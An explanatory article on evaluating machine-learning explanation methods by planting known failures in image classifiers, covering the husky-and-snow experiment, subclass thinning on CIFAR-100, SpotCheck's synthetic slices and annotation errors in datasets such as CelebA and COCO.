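# Building datasets with known model failures to test explanation methods

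## Why explanation methods need failures with a known cause

In machine learning, an explanation method is a tool for showing why a model gives its outputs, or where and why it fails. These tools are hard to test because nobody knows the true explanation for an ordinary model's behavior. Researchers can address this by altering the training data so that the model makes a systematic error they chose, called a planted failure. They know the correct explanation for this error in advance, so they can check whether the explanation method finds the error.

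### How a classifier learns, and what its average hides

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, for instance photographs into "wolf" and "husky". Its developers don't write down rules for telling the classes apart. They collect examples that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels. If xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label, h the classifier and ℓ a loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), training looks for the h that makes this average as small as possible:

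(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Developers then measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training.

Because the formula is an average, large groups of examples count for more than small ones. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason models often have good accuracy overall but poor accuracy on minority groups. The formula also doesn't measure whether a model gets the right answer for the right reasons. In their illustration, the task is to tell circles from stars, and most of the circles are red and most of the stars purple. A model can do well by relying on colour, but it will then misclassify the purple circles. Colour here is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not define the class.

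The purple circles are also a slice, a set of examples sharing an attribute that a person can name. Here, a variant is a slice made up of one form of a class, such as white dogs among dogs. A rare slice makes up only a small share of its class in the training data, which makes a failure on it easy to miss. If white dogs are 3 percent of the dog photographs and a classifier gets all of them wrong and every other dog right, its accuracy on dogs is still 97 percent.

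The best-known real case is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They scored it by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The model reached 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients with a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and only 0.77 on patients without one. Drains appeared in 80 percent of the positive test images, so treated patients dominated the overall score, while the model did worst on the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger. Nobody had labelled the drains beforehand; a radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through the model's errors. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later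 reported that a pneumothorax model's confidence was consistently higher on images with drains, whether or not the patient had the disease.

Newer models still have this problem. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, found one with 92.34 percent accuracy overall and 65.91 percent on its worst subgroup. Average accuracy can even stay nearly the same when the problem gets better or worse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), most ways of rebalancing the classes barely changed average accuracy on four standard benchmarks, but changed accuracy on the worst group much more.

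Auditors can split their results by whatever the records contain, such as age or sex. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this check cannot detect failures tied to anything the records leave out. The records left out drains, which is why there is interest in tools that might find the failure without a label for it.

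### What explanation methods produce

The oldest family of explanation methods in regular use produces heatmaps, also called feature attributions or saliency maps. A heatmap scores each part of an input by its importance to the output, and appears on a photograph as a coloured overlay. Some methods compute the scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output shifts when a pixel changes slightly. Others hide pieces of the image and measure how the output changes. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, surveys both kinds.

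Concept scores explain a model's output in terms of concepts rather than pixels. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as snow, and the method measures how strongly the model's internal representation of that concept shifts the output towards a given class.

Another approach lists influential training examples, ranked by how much the prediction would change if each had been left out of training. If a prediction depends on a few mislabelled photographs, those photographs should be at the top of the list.

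Slice discovery methods look directly for the group of examples on which a model fails. They take a trained model and labelled held-out data, represent each example as a list of numbers so that similar examples lie close together, and search for clusters where errors are concentrated. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) represents images and text in the same space, so it can also describe each cluster in words.

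### The missing ground truth

Suppose a heatmap for a cancer prediction highlights the top-left corner of the X-ray, where there is no tissue. The explanation method may be broken, or the model may really be using that corner. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which the training images come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and only the cancer centre stamps the time in that corner. The heatmap looks equally odd whether the method is broken or the model uses the corner. A heatmap that highlighted the lung would look fine, but it could still be wrong about what the model used.

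While designing a heatmap method, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation method, or either of these from side effects of altering the input. They relied on axioms instead, for example that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero score. Axioms can rule out some bad methods, but they can't show that a particular heatmap is right. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, likewise wrote that numerical tests are scarce because nobody knows which features matter to the model. Zhou and colleagues add that, on natural data, the spurious cues people most want a heatmap to expose are unknown by definition.

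Several substitutes are in use, and each has a flaw. Comparing the explanation with human judgement measures what *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, calls plausibility. Testing fidelity, the match between the explanation and what the model actually does, requires data built so that the right answer is known. Plausibility and fidelity can easily differ. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where the important pixels include the leaf it sits on, and a model may well use the leaf.

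A popular alternative deletes the parts of the input with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. Zhou and colleagues give the counterexample of a model that outputs "yes" if either of two features is present. When an input has both, deleting one changes nothing, so that feature looks useless in the test, although the model depends on the pair. Deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone.

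*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations, and further studies that found many widely used ones unreliable. The paper attributes much of this problem to the lack of any outside reference.

Failures with a known cause also help separate two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the world, and the features that drive the model's prediction, which may be spurious. An explanation method has to identify the second kind. If a classifier relies on the background, a heatmap that highlights the animal is wrong, however sensible it looks. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) notes that an explanation can also be correct about the model but differ from the one the dataset's makers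 expected, because the model learned something else.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) show how far a plausible explanation can mislead. They tested models that take in images and write text by asking them yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Two of the models detected none of 432 pneumothorax cases, yet wrote fluent reasons for their answers, such as lung fields being "well-expanded". Both models' overall accuracy was close to guessing, which was some sign of a problem, but their written reasons gave no sign of one. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could pick out the pneumothorax cases, so that activity contained the relevant information, and the stated reasons were a poor guide to what had gone wrong.

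Slice discovery methods are also hard to evaluate on real data. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses "blindspot" for a slice on which a model does significantly worse than on the rest of the data. Nobody can list and check every nameable group of images in a real dataset, so nobody has a complete list of a model's blindspots. When a method reports an unexpected slice, that slice may be a false alarm or a discovery.

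### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known planted failure comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a heatmap method still in wide use. LIME cuts an image into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches hidden. It runs the classifier on every copy, then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. Each patch's weight in the formula is its importance score.

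To test whether such explanations help people, the researchers deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained logistic regression, a basic classifier, on the output of an early layer of Inception, an image network from Google. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

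The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The researchers asked whether the participants trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The participants then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each participant had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

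| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large shift, though Ribeiro and colleagues themselves call the sample small. The design also leaves some room for doubt. The same people answered twice, no comparison group took a second look without explanations, and nobody rated a sound classifier under the same conditions, so some of the lost trust could be general suspicion. But because the researchers had put the snow there themselves, they could mark the participants' answers right or wrong.

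LIME hides a patch by filling it with the patch's own average colour, which Sokol and Flach (2020) later criticised in *LIMEtree*. For snow that average is off-white, so the "removed" snow still looks like snow, and the classifier may hardly react. They tested the husky photograph on a standard pre-trained Inception network, which gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83 percent. The probability was still 77 percent when all patches but one were filled with their average colours, but it fell to 9 percent when they were filled with black. Their *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020) adds that evenly coloured patches may be effectively impossible to hide in this way.

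This objection damages the original result less than it might seem. Sokol and Flach did not test the deliberately bad classifier. If anything, their objection suggests that the heatmap would miss the snow, since a patch LIME cannot hide should get a low score, but the complaint about the husky picture is that LIME made the snow look important. The 2016 paper also describes hidden patches as "grayed out", which may not mean the same as average colour.

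The objection has held up better as a warning about LIME in general. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) confirms that average colour is still the default filler, and shows a photograph of a band-aid in which LIME failed to rank the band-aid as most important with any of eight ways of choosing the filler colour. The paper's evidence that the band-aid should have ranked first is that another explanation method, the gradient, pointed to it, so this example also lacks ground truth.

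### The steps of a planted-failure test

Later work turned the husky idea into a procedure that researchers can repeat across many classes and models.

1. They choose a variant, such as beavers among aquatic mammals, in a base dataset: an annotated collection detailed enough to show which images contain it.
2. They alter the data so that a model trained on it should fail in the chosen way.
3. They train a model on the altered data.
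4. They check on held-out data that the model really fails there. This can't be taken for granted, since a model that could use a timestamp may rely on the medical signs instead. The share of attempts in which the intended failure appears is the induction rate.
5. They run the explanation method without giving it the answer, and score its output against the failure they planted.

Researchers can do the second step in three main ways, which Eyuboglu and colleagues drew from a survey of failures reported in real models. They can remove some or all examples of the variant from the training data, so the model has little chance to learn it. They can make a cue correlate with the label, as with the snow, so the model learns the cue and fails where it is missing or misplaced. Or they can mislabel examples of the variant, so the model learns the wrong answer for them.

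## Choosing the variant and finding the examples that show it

To plant a failure on beavers, researchers need to know which training and held-out images show beavers. Hardly any dataset labels every variant someone might think of, so in practice the base dataset's annotations determine which failures researchers can plant.

### Class hierarchies and attribute labels

The easiest source of variants is a class hierarchy, because the variants already have names and no new images need labeling. ImageNet, for example, has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, arranged as a tree. Researchers can train a model on a broad class and use one of the narrower classes beneath it as the variant. Eyuboglu and colleagues got their rare slices of photographs this way.

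The tree comes from WordNet, a database of English words. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests built from ImageNet subclasses, points out that WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings, not of objects. Broad classes taken straight from it are uneven. Swapping one type of bread for another is a very different change from swapping one mammal species for another, so leaving a subclass out of training can handicap the model mildly in one class and severely in another. *BREEDS* rearranged the tree by hand and dropped some classes that didn't fit.

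Attribute labels allow finer choices. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "bald" or "smiling". Researchers can make one attribute the class and another the variant or the cue. But many of the labels are wrong. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two agreed at least 95 percent of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about high cheekbones in 512 images, which is no better than chance, but about eyeglasses in only three, all of people with glasses pushed up onto their heads.

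For the 12 consistent attributes, Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels against a consensus of two people. Five of the 12 show the range:

| Attribute | Wrong among images labelled "yes" | Wrong among images labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The necklace figure may make the labels look worse than they are, because the checkers saw cropped faces and the original labellers may have seen whole photographs. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) searched part of CelebA for label errors with an algorithm. It estimated that about 15 percent of the images have a wrong label, and found that the "no beard" label is often missing from images where it applies.

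Even the small error rates in the right-hand column matter when a variant is rare. Wu and colleagues also collected 10,136 duplicate photographs, of which 306 have the "bald" label. If the error rates in the table held there, about 173 of the 306 would show bald people, and so would about 40 of the 9,830 photographs without the label. Researchers who removed every photograph labelled "bald" would miss nearly a fifth of those showing bald people and discard about 130 showing people with hair. These estimates are rough because the 0.4 percent comes from only four wrong labels out of 972. Still, it would not be very surprising if a model continued to recognise bald people after such a removal.

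### Object annotations

COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, records which of 80 kinds of object appear in each picture, so a variant can be defined by a combination of objects, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. Visual Genome, another annotated collection, also records the attributes of objects and the relationships between them.

Plumb and colleagues chose variants from COCO at random. They set a broad task, such as detecting whether a picture contains an animal, and picked one kind of animal. About half the time they also picked a non-animal object and made its presence or absence part of the variant. They dropped every photograph containing two kinds of animal, because a picture of a zebra next to an elephant would belong to the zebra variant and also count as an elephant picture outside it. They also required at least 100 training photographs with the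 second object and at least 100 without it, guessing that models learn larger failures more easily.

COCO's annotations don't record texture, so researchers can't use them to plant a failure on striped sofas. The annotations are also weaker evidence that an object is absent than that it is present, because "without a backpack" only means that nobody marked a backpack. This is a bigger problem in Visual Genome, whose annotators described what they noticed instead of working through a fixed list.

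### Tags from a vision-language model

Most image collections have no such annotations. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that structured metadata is hard to get for images. It describes an earlier tool, ConceptSlicer, that runs a segmentation model (one that marks which pixels belong to which object) over the images and uses the output as metadata. Researchers can then search for images with a bus and no car. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, allows broader searches because it can judge whether an image fits almost any description.

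*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) used simulated data to test how good the tags have to be. The data had 162 slices, about 30 of them weak by design, and tags with varying amounts of error to imitate CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. With labelling quality above 80 percent, the search found practically the same weak slices as with perfect labels. With quality between 10 and 40 percent, one version of the search found only the few slices where the errors were most concentrated. Bad tags mostly caused the search to miss weak slices and rarely caused it to report false ones.

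Dilution explains much of this. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of a variant wrong and 10 percent of everything else. If half the images tagged as the variant are something else, the error rate on the tagged images is only 35 percent, so a planted failure would look much weaker than it is.

The choice of tagging model matters too. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried three models for deciding whether images match a description in their slice discovery method. With SigLIP, a fast model of the same type as CLIP, 51 percent of the top ten images for a slice belonged to it. The figure was 71 percent with GPT-4o and 69 percent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that runs on a single chip. GPT-4o took five minutes per 1,000 images, and Qwen took ten seconds.

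Choosing the examples can also be circular. DOMINO, the slice discovery method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, can use CLIP to represent images. If researchers also used CLIP to decide which images show the variant, DOMINO would get credit for repeating CLIP's mistakes. It seems safer to tag the images with a model that none of the tested methods uses, and to have people check a sample.

### Drawn scenes and SpotCheck's generator

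Drawn scenes need no annotators, because the program that draws an image already has a record of everything in it. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a generator of this kind, to test slice discovery methods. The model's task is always to tell whether the image contains a square. Each dataset and its slices come about as follows:

1. The generator starts with a background and a square, and adds one to three other kinds of object from rectangles, circles and text.
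2. It picks 6 to 8 attributes that will vary. These always include whether each object is present. It draws the rest at random from the objects' size, colour (blue or orange) and texture (solid or striped), the number of squares, and the background's colour (white or grey) and texture (plain or speckled). Everything else keeps a default value.
3. For each image, it gives every varying attribute one of its two values with equal chance, and places the objects at random without overlap. It also records whether the square is above or below the middle.
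4. It defines one to three slices, each by 5 to 7 attribute values. One example is a speckled background with an orange striped square and some text, which takes five values: background texture, square present, square colour, square texture, text present.

Each value has roughly a one-in-two chance, so a slice defined by five values contains about 1 image in 32, and a slice defined by seven contains about 1 in 128.

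Plumb and colleagues use two constraints to keep the random slices sensible, one of which they call feasibility. Purely random choices could produce "there is no circle, and the circle is blue", which describes no possible image. So the generator always picks an object's presence before any of its other attributes, and sets it to "present" as soon as the slice mentions one of those attributes.

The other constraint rules out ambiguity, meaning sets of slices that someone could describe equally well in another way. Their example has just two varying attributes, X and Y. To make it concrete, let X = 1 mean that the circle is orange and Y = 1 that the background is grey, with 100 images for each of the four combinations. The researchers plant two slices:

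- B₁: X = 1 (200 images)
- B₂: X = 0 and Y = 1 (100 images)

The model now fails whenever the circle is orange or the background is grey. A slice discovery method reports these two groups:

- B₁′: X = 1 and Y = 0 (100 images)
- B₂′: Y = 1 (200 images)

Together, the reported groups contain exactly the 300 images on which the model fails, so the report is as accurate as the researchers' own description. But the scoring compares each group with each slice separately. Under the strictest scoring, a reported group counts towards a planted slice only if all of the group's images are in that slice, and the slice counts as found only if such groups together contain all of its images.

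| Reported group | Share of it inside B₁ | Share of it inside B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| B₁′ | 100% | 0% |
| B₂′ | 50% | 50% |

B₁′ counts towards B₁ but covers only half of it. B₂′ overlaps both planted slices, so it counts towards neither. The method is therefore scored as finding none of the two slices, even though it described the failure perfectly. The score is still zero if both requirements are relaxed to 80 percent, as Plumb and colleagues did in their SpotCheck experiments.

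The problem arises because B₂ and the part of B₁ with a grey background differ only in the colour of the circle, so together they form the slice "grey background", which is also valid. SpotCheck therefore requires any two slices to have different values for at least two of the same attributes. With only X and Y, no set of three slices meets this requirement, and only two pairs do: (X = 0, Y = 0) with (X = 1, Y = 1), and (X = 0, Y = 1) with (X = 1, Y = 0).

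Under this rule, every new slice must differ from all the earlier ones, which takes more varying attributes and longer definitions. Plumb and colleagues also note that the slices in larger sets are more closely related to each other. They chose their ranges (6 to 8 attributes, 5 to 7 values) so that every combination could still satisfy both constraints. But a dataset with three planted slices differs from a dataset with one in more than the number of slices, so comparisons between them are slightly harder to interpret than they look.

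### Variants that differ in more than the named attribute

In photographs, a variant nearly always differs from the rest of its class in several ways at once. Beavers differ from whales in shape, and they also appear on riverbanks rather than in the open sea. If researchers remove the beavers, they also remove most of the riverbanks. If the model then fails on beavers and a heatmap highlights the bank, the heatmap may be right about the cause, even though the answer key lists "beaver".

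Plumb and colleagues also worry that, in their COCO tests, a model can do badly on a planted slice overall because of a smaller group within it that the annotations don't name. They also give examples from DOMINO's results where the slice was "people wearing glasses" and the method returned men wearing glasses. A reader of that output might conclude that the model treats men and women differently. Plumb and colleagues attribute the result to the method being too narrow. They are probably right, but confirming this would require comparing the model's errors on men and women with glasses.

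Researchers can separate features that tend to occur together by generating the photographs. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used a text-to-image model to produce pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, with 3,168 pictures for each combination needed. Any breed can then appear on any background. The generator sometimes omitted parts of the prompt, even the dog, so Lynch and colleagues ran a captioning model over the pictures and kept only those whose captions contained important keywords, such as "dog". This filter catches missing dogs, but the word "dog" in a caption doesn't confirm that the dog is a corgi.

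Editing gives tighter control, since the two images in a pair can share everything except one attribute. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made two collections of such pairs and used them to test sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. A feature that stands for a striped breast should switch on when an edit changes the breast pattern to stripes and leaves everything else the same. Such pairs could also help with planted failures, by showing whether the model's answer depends on the planted attribute.

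Klotz and colleagues built their first collection, synCUB, from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes. They gave an image-editing model, Flux2, one photograph to change and another showing the wanted attribute, and told it to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, they used the same model to remove all instances of one kind of object from a COCO photograph. They chose the kind with the fewest instances in the picture and, in a tie, the one with the largest area. They did not try adding objects, because a car inserted where a table used to be would rarely look plausible.

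| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or kinds of object covered | 43 | 79 |

Such edits often go wrong, even when they pass an automatic check. A classifier trained on the original photographs flagged pairs where either image didn't get the expected label. In synCOCO, people also looked at the 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 36 percent of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. They rejected every pair in which the object was a computer mouse.

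For synCUB, people reviewed only the flagged pairs and removed 130. Klotz and colleagues later mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and reviewed them without knowing which were which. They rejected 10.7 percent of the unflagged pairs, and so estimated the remaining error in synCUB at roughly 10 percent. The actual error may be higher, because the blind review also rejected 20.7 percent of the flagged pairs, whereas the original review had removed only about 8 percent of them. Some bad edits therefore probably remain among those pairs too.

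Editing also can't fix problems in the original annotations. In CUB, Klotz and colleagues found birds with orange plumage labelled as not having orange upperparts. Some of these labels were technically right because the orange was on the underside, but other labels in the dataset were wrong, such as a striped breast without the "striped" label.

### Too few held-out examples

A rare variant is a natural choice for a planted failure, but it is also the hardest to measure. If a model's true accuracy on a slice is p and the slice has n held-out images, the measured accuracy has a 95 percent margin of error of about

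±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 this gives 28 percentage points with 12 images, 14 points with 50, and 10 points with 100. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. Eyuboglu and colleagues require a ten-point drop in accuracy before they say a model fails on a slice, and with 50 images a drop of that size can easily be noise.

The problem gets worse if the held-out data is as lopsided as the training data. When a variant makes up 1 percent of a class and there are 1,000 held-out images of the class, the test has only about 10 images of the variant. Researchers can make the variant more common in the held-out data than in the training data. This improves the measurement, but it also makes the explanation method's search easier than in real use, where the variant is rare everywhere. Plumb and colleagues instead redivided the whole COCO dataset into 66,874 training images and 44,584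 test images.

### Random variants or ones the model already finds hard

Once the data is annotated, researchers have to pick a variant. If they pick at random, they can vary the size, number and type of slices independently and so tell which of these makes a failure hard to find. However, many of the variants picked this way turn out to be easy for the model. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) examined 886 public test cases from the benchmark of Eyuboglu and colleagues and found some slices on which the model did better than its overall average. It kept only the slice on which the model did worst in each case.

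A common remedy is to keep the worst variant. A similar rule for CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, takes the worst subclass. Lynch and colleagues took a comparable approach to backgrounds, sorting random combinations of dog breeds and backgrounds into easy, medium and hard by how well a standard classifier did on them. They don't explain why some combinations are harder.

Choosing hard variants makes a failure more likely, but the failure may then have a cause that the answer key doesn't list. If a model already confuses beavers with otters, removing some of the beaver images from the training data adds a second cause. The explanation that beavers look like otters would be true but would receive no credit, because the answer key lists only the removed images.

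A subclass can have the lowest measured accuracy just by chance. Suppose 20 subclasses each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and are tested on 50 held-out images each. The lowest of the 20 scores will on average be about 70 percent by chance alone. Researchers who pick the worst subclass should measure its accuracy again on images they didn't use to choose it.

GESD, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues at Apple published with their method in 2025, goes furthest in starting from what models find hard. It covers object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects, and segmentation. They built it in four steps:

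1. They ran four detectors and one segmentation model on about 12,000 images from COCO, a driving dataset and a face dataset, and pooled the objects the models had missed and the ones they had wrongly reported.
2. Three senior computer vision researchers studied the pooled mistakes and wrote descriptions of recurring failures, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Examples are dumpsters mistaken for trucks and closed umbrellas that the model misses.
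3. Annotators spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects fit which description, and corrected the boxes and outlines as they went.
4. For every object outside the described slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer, so that no other failures remained.

These are mistakes that models really make, and several depend on relations between objects that no simple label captures, such as a bicycle seen from the front with a person riding it. This is an improvement over zebras and glasses. Six of the 42 slices, including the closed umbrella, appear in both lists with the same number of examples, so there are somewhat fewer distinct slices. They range from 2,449 examples for red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs to 12 for open suitcases, where the margin of error is very large.

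The last step also removed any failure the three experts overlooked, so methods can't get credit for finding it. GESD records where the models fail, but nobody planted these failures, so their causes remain guesses. Some of the segmentation slices have a cause in their name, as in "Open book missed due to shape variation". Shape variation may well be the cause, but the models could also have seen too few open books in training. GESD can therefore test whether a method finds the open books, but not whether an explanation of the failure is correct.

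## Removing or thinning out a variant in the training data

The simplest way to plant a failure is to give the model few training examples of the variant, or none. Because training minimises an average loss, a model may not learn a rare slice, as Eyuboglu and colleagues point out. If a variant makes up a share α of its class, the average loss for that class is

(1 − α) × (average loss on the rest of the class) + α × (average loss on the variant)

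Suppose α is 0.02 and the model's average loss on the variant falls from 2 to 0.1. This lowers the average loss for the class by only 0.038. Lowering the average loss on the other 98 percent of the class by 0.04 would reduce the class average slightly more, even if the model got no better at the variant.

This can't be the whole explanation, because large networks often train until they fit nearly every example, including the rare ones. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, report almost no training error on a dataset they had altered in this way, and suggest that the network may have memorised the few examples of the rare slice. The loss on those examples is then tiny, but the model can still fail on new ones, because it can memorise 50 photographs of beavers without learning what other beavers look like. So the number of rare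 examples probably matters, as well as their share of the data.

Rarity also doesn't guarantee a failure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detected 98.1 percent of all hip fractures on X-rays but only 91.1 percent of cervical ones, which made up 13 percent of the total. However, a rare subclass did better than average in a second model, which sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. Metal hardware appeared in only 11 percent of the abnormal images, yet the model's AUC was 0.98 on these and 0.91 overall. Its AUC was only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43 percent of the abnormal images. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, whereas degenerative disease is subtle and was often mislabeled in the dataset.

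### How many examples to keep

Once Eyuboglu and colleagues have chosen a subclass, they rebuild the dataset so that it makes up a share α of its class, with α between 0.01 and 0.1. If the class has m other examples and the researchers keep k examples of the subclass, then

k / (k + m) = α

k = αk + αm

k(1 − α) = αm

k = αm / (1 − α)

Keeping αm examples instead would leave slightly too few. With m = 800 and α = 0.1, that is 80 examples out of 880, or 9.1 percent.

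The same share of a class can mean very different numbers of examples. The table compares a class with 800 examples besides the variant to a class made from ten ImageNet subclasses of about 1,200 photographs each, which has about 10,800 besides the variant.

| Other examples in the class | Keep for α = 0.01 | Keep for α = 0.05 | Keep for α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 42 | 89 |
| 10,800 | 109 | 568 | 1,200 |

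A network may learn much about beavers from 568 photographs but little from 42, although their share is 5 percent in both cases. Test results are easier to interpret if researchers report the number of examples as well as the share. In the larger class, α = 0.1 requires no removal because each of the ten equal subclasses already makes up 10 percent.

Of the 1,235 test cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues built with trained models, 202 have rare slices: 177 in photographs, 15 in chest X-rays and 10 in recordings of brain activity.

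Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) used this method in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, applying it to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They reduced side-view X-rays to 2 percent of the positive training images. Each training set had 1,000 images, so it contained at most 20 side views of an enlarged heart. They trained networks from scratch on 100 random samples of the data and required an accuracy gap of at least ten points between images with and without the chosen attribute.

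They then ran an extended version of DOMINO on held-out sets in which the rare slice made up 20 percent of the images, which made it easier to find. When the method used only the images, on average 62 percent of the top ten images in its best group belonged to the slice. The figure was 91 percent when it used only the metadata stored with each X-ray, but the metadata include the X-ray's angle, which largely identifies the slice. The search still wasn't trivial, because only about 30 percent of the classifier's errors had the planted attribute.

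### Thinning 20 subclasses of CIFAR-100

Jain and colleagues planted a rare variant in every class of CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes with five subclasses each and 500 training photographs per subclass. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a first model on the original training data and found the subclass it did worst on in each broad class. These included beavers among aquatic mammals, sharks among fish, lamps among household electrical devices and babies among people.
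2. They divided the original training data into 40 percent for training, 20 percent for held-out data and 40 percent to keep in reserve. This gave about 200 training photographs per subclass.
3. They removed 75 percent of the chosen subclass from the training part. About 50 beavers remained among 850 aquatic mammals, or 6 percent, which is within the range that Eyuboglu and colleagues use.
4. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, to predict the broad class.
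5. They ran the network on the held-out photographs and recorded which ones it got right.

Their explanation method looks for a simple pattern in those successes and errors. It uses CLIP to turn each held-out photograph into a list of numbers x. For each broad class, it then fits a linear classifier, called a support vector machine, that predicts whether the network got the photograph right. The classifier's output is

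h(x) = w · x + b

A positive value predicts a correct answer and a negative value predicts an error. Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

where yᵢ is 1 if the network got photograph i right and −1 if it got it wrong. The sum penalises photographs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term favours a wide margin between the two groups, and C sets the balance between these aims. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so it can't account for every odd mistake separately. It has to find something that many of the errors have in common, and w is the direction in CLIP's space that separates the successes from the errors.

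CLIP also places text in this space, so the method can put the direction into words. The researchers wrote one caption for each of the five subclasses, such as "a photo of a beaver". If c is CLIP's representation of that caption and r is its representation of a general caption for the whole class, the method computes

d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

This is roughly what "beaver" adds to "aquatic mammal". The caption with the lowest h(d) is the method's description of the failure.

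The caption for the thinned subclass ranked first in 16 of the 20 broad classes (80 percent) and in the top two in 19 (95 percent). Random choice would average 4 and 8. This is a strong result, but the test was easier than most real searches because the method had only five captions to choose from, and one was always correct. The researchers also thinned only the training data, so beavers still made up about a fifth of the held-out aquatic mammals.

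To try to repair the failure, Jain and colleagues added the reserve photographs with the lowest h(x) in each broad class to the training data. This raised accuracy on the thinned subclasses more than adding random photographs or those on which the network was least confident. One would expect this improvement if a shortage of examples had caused the failure, but extra photographs of a difficult subclass would probably help even if nobody had thinned it.

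### What picking the worst subclass does to the test

A subclass may be hard for a network even if nobody has thinned it out. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without thinning any particular subclass. It classified 54.6 percent of aquatic mammals correctly, but only 34 percent of beavers and 37 percent of whales. Beavers would therefore have met a requirement of a ten-point accuracy gap before anyone removed photographs of them. If a method reports beavers after they are thinned out, it has correctly found where the network fails, but it might have reported them even without the thinning.

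Two results from a further experiment suggest that the thinning mattered. Jain and colleagues removed different fractions of each chosen subclass, starting at 10 percent. As they removed more, the linear classifier predicted the network's errors better, and more of those errors were on the thinned subclass. If beavers were simply hard to classify, the amount removed should have made little difference.

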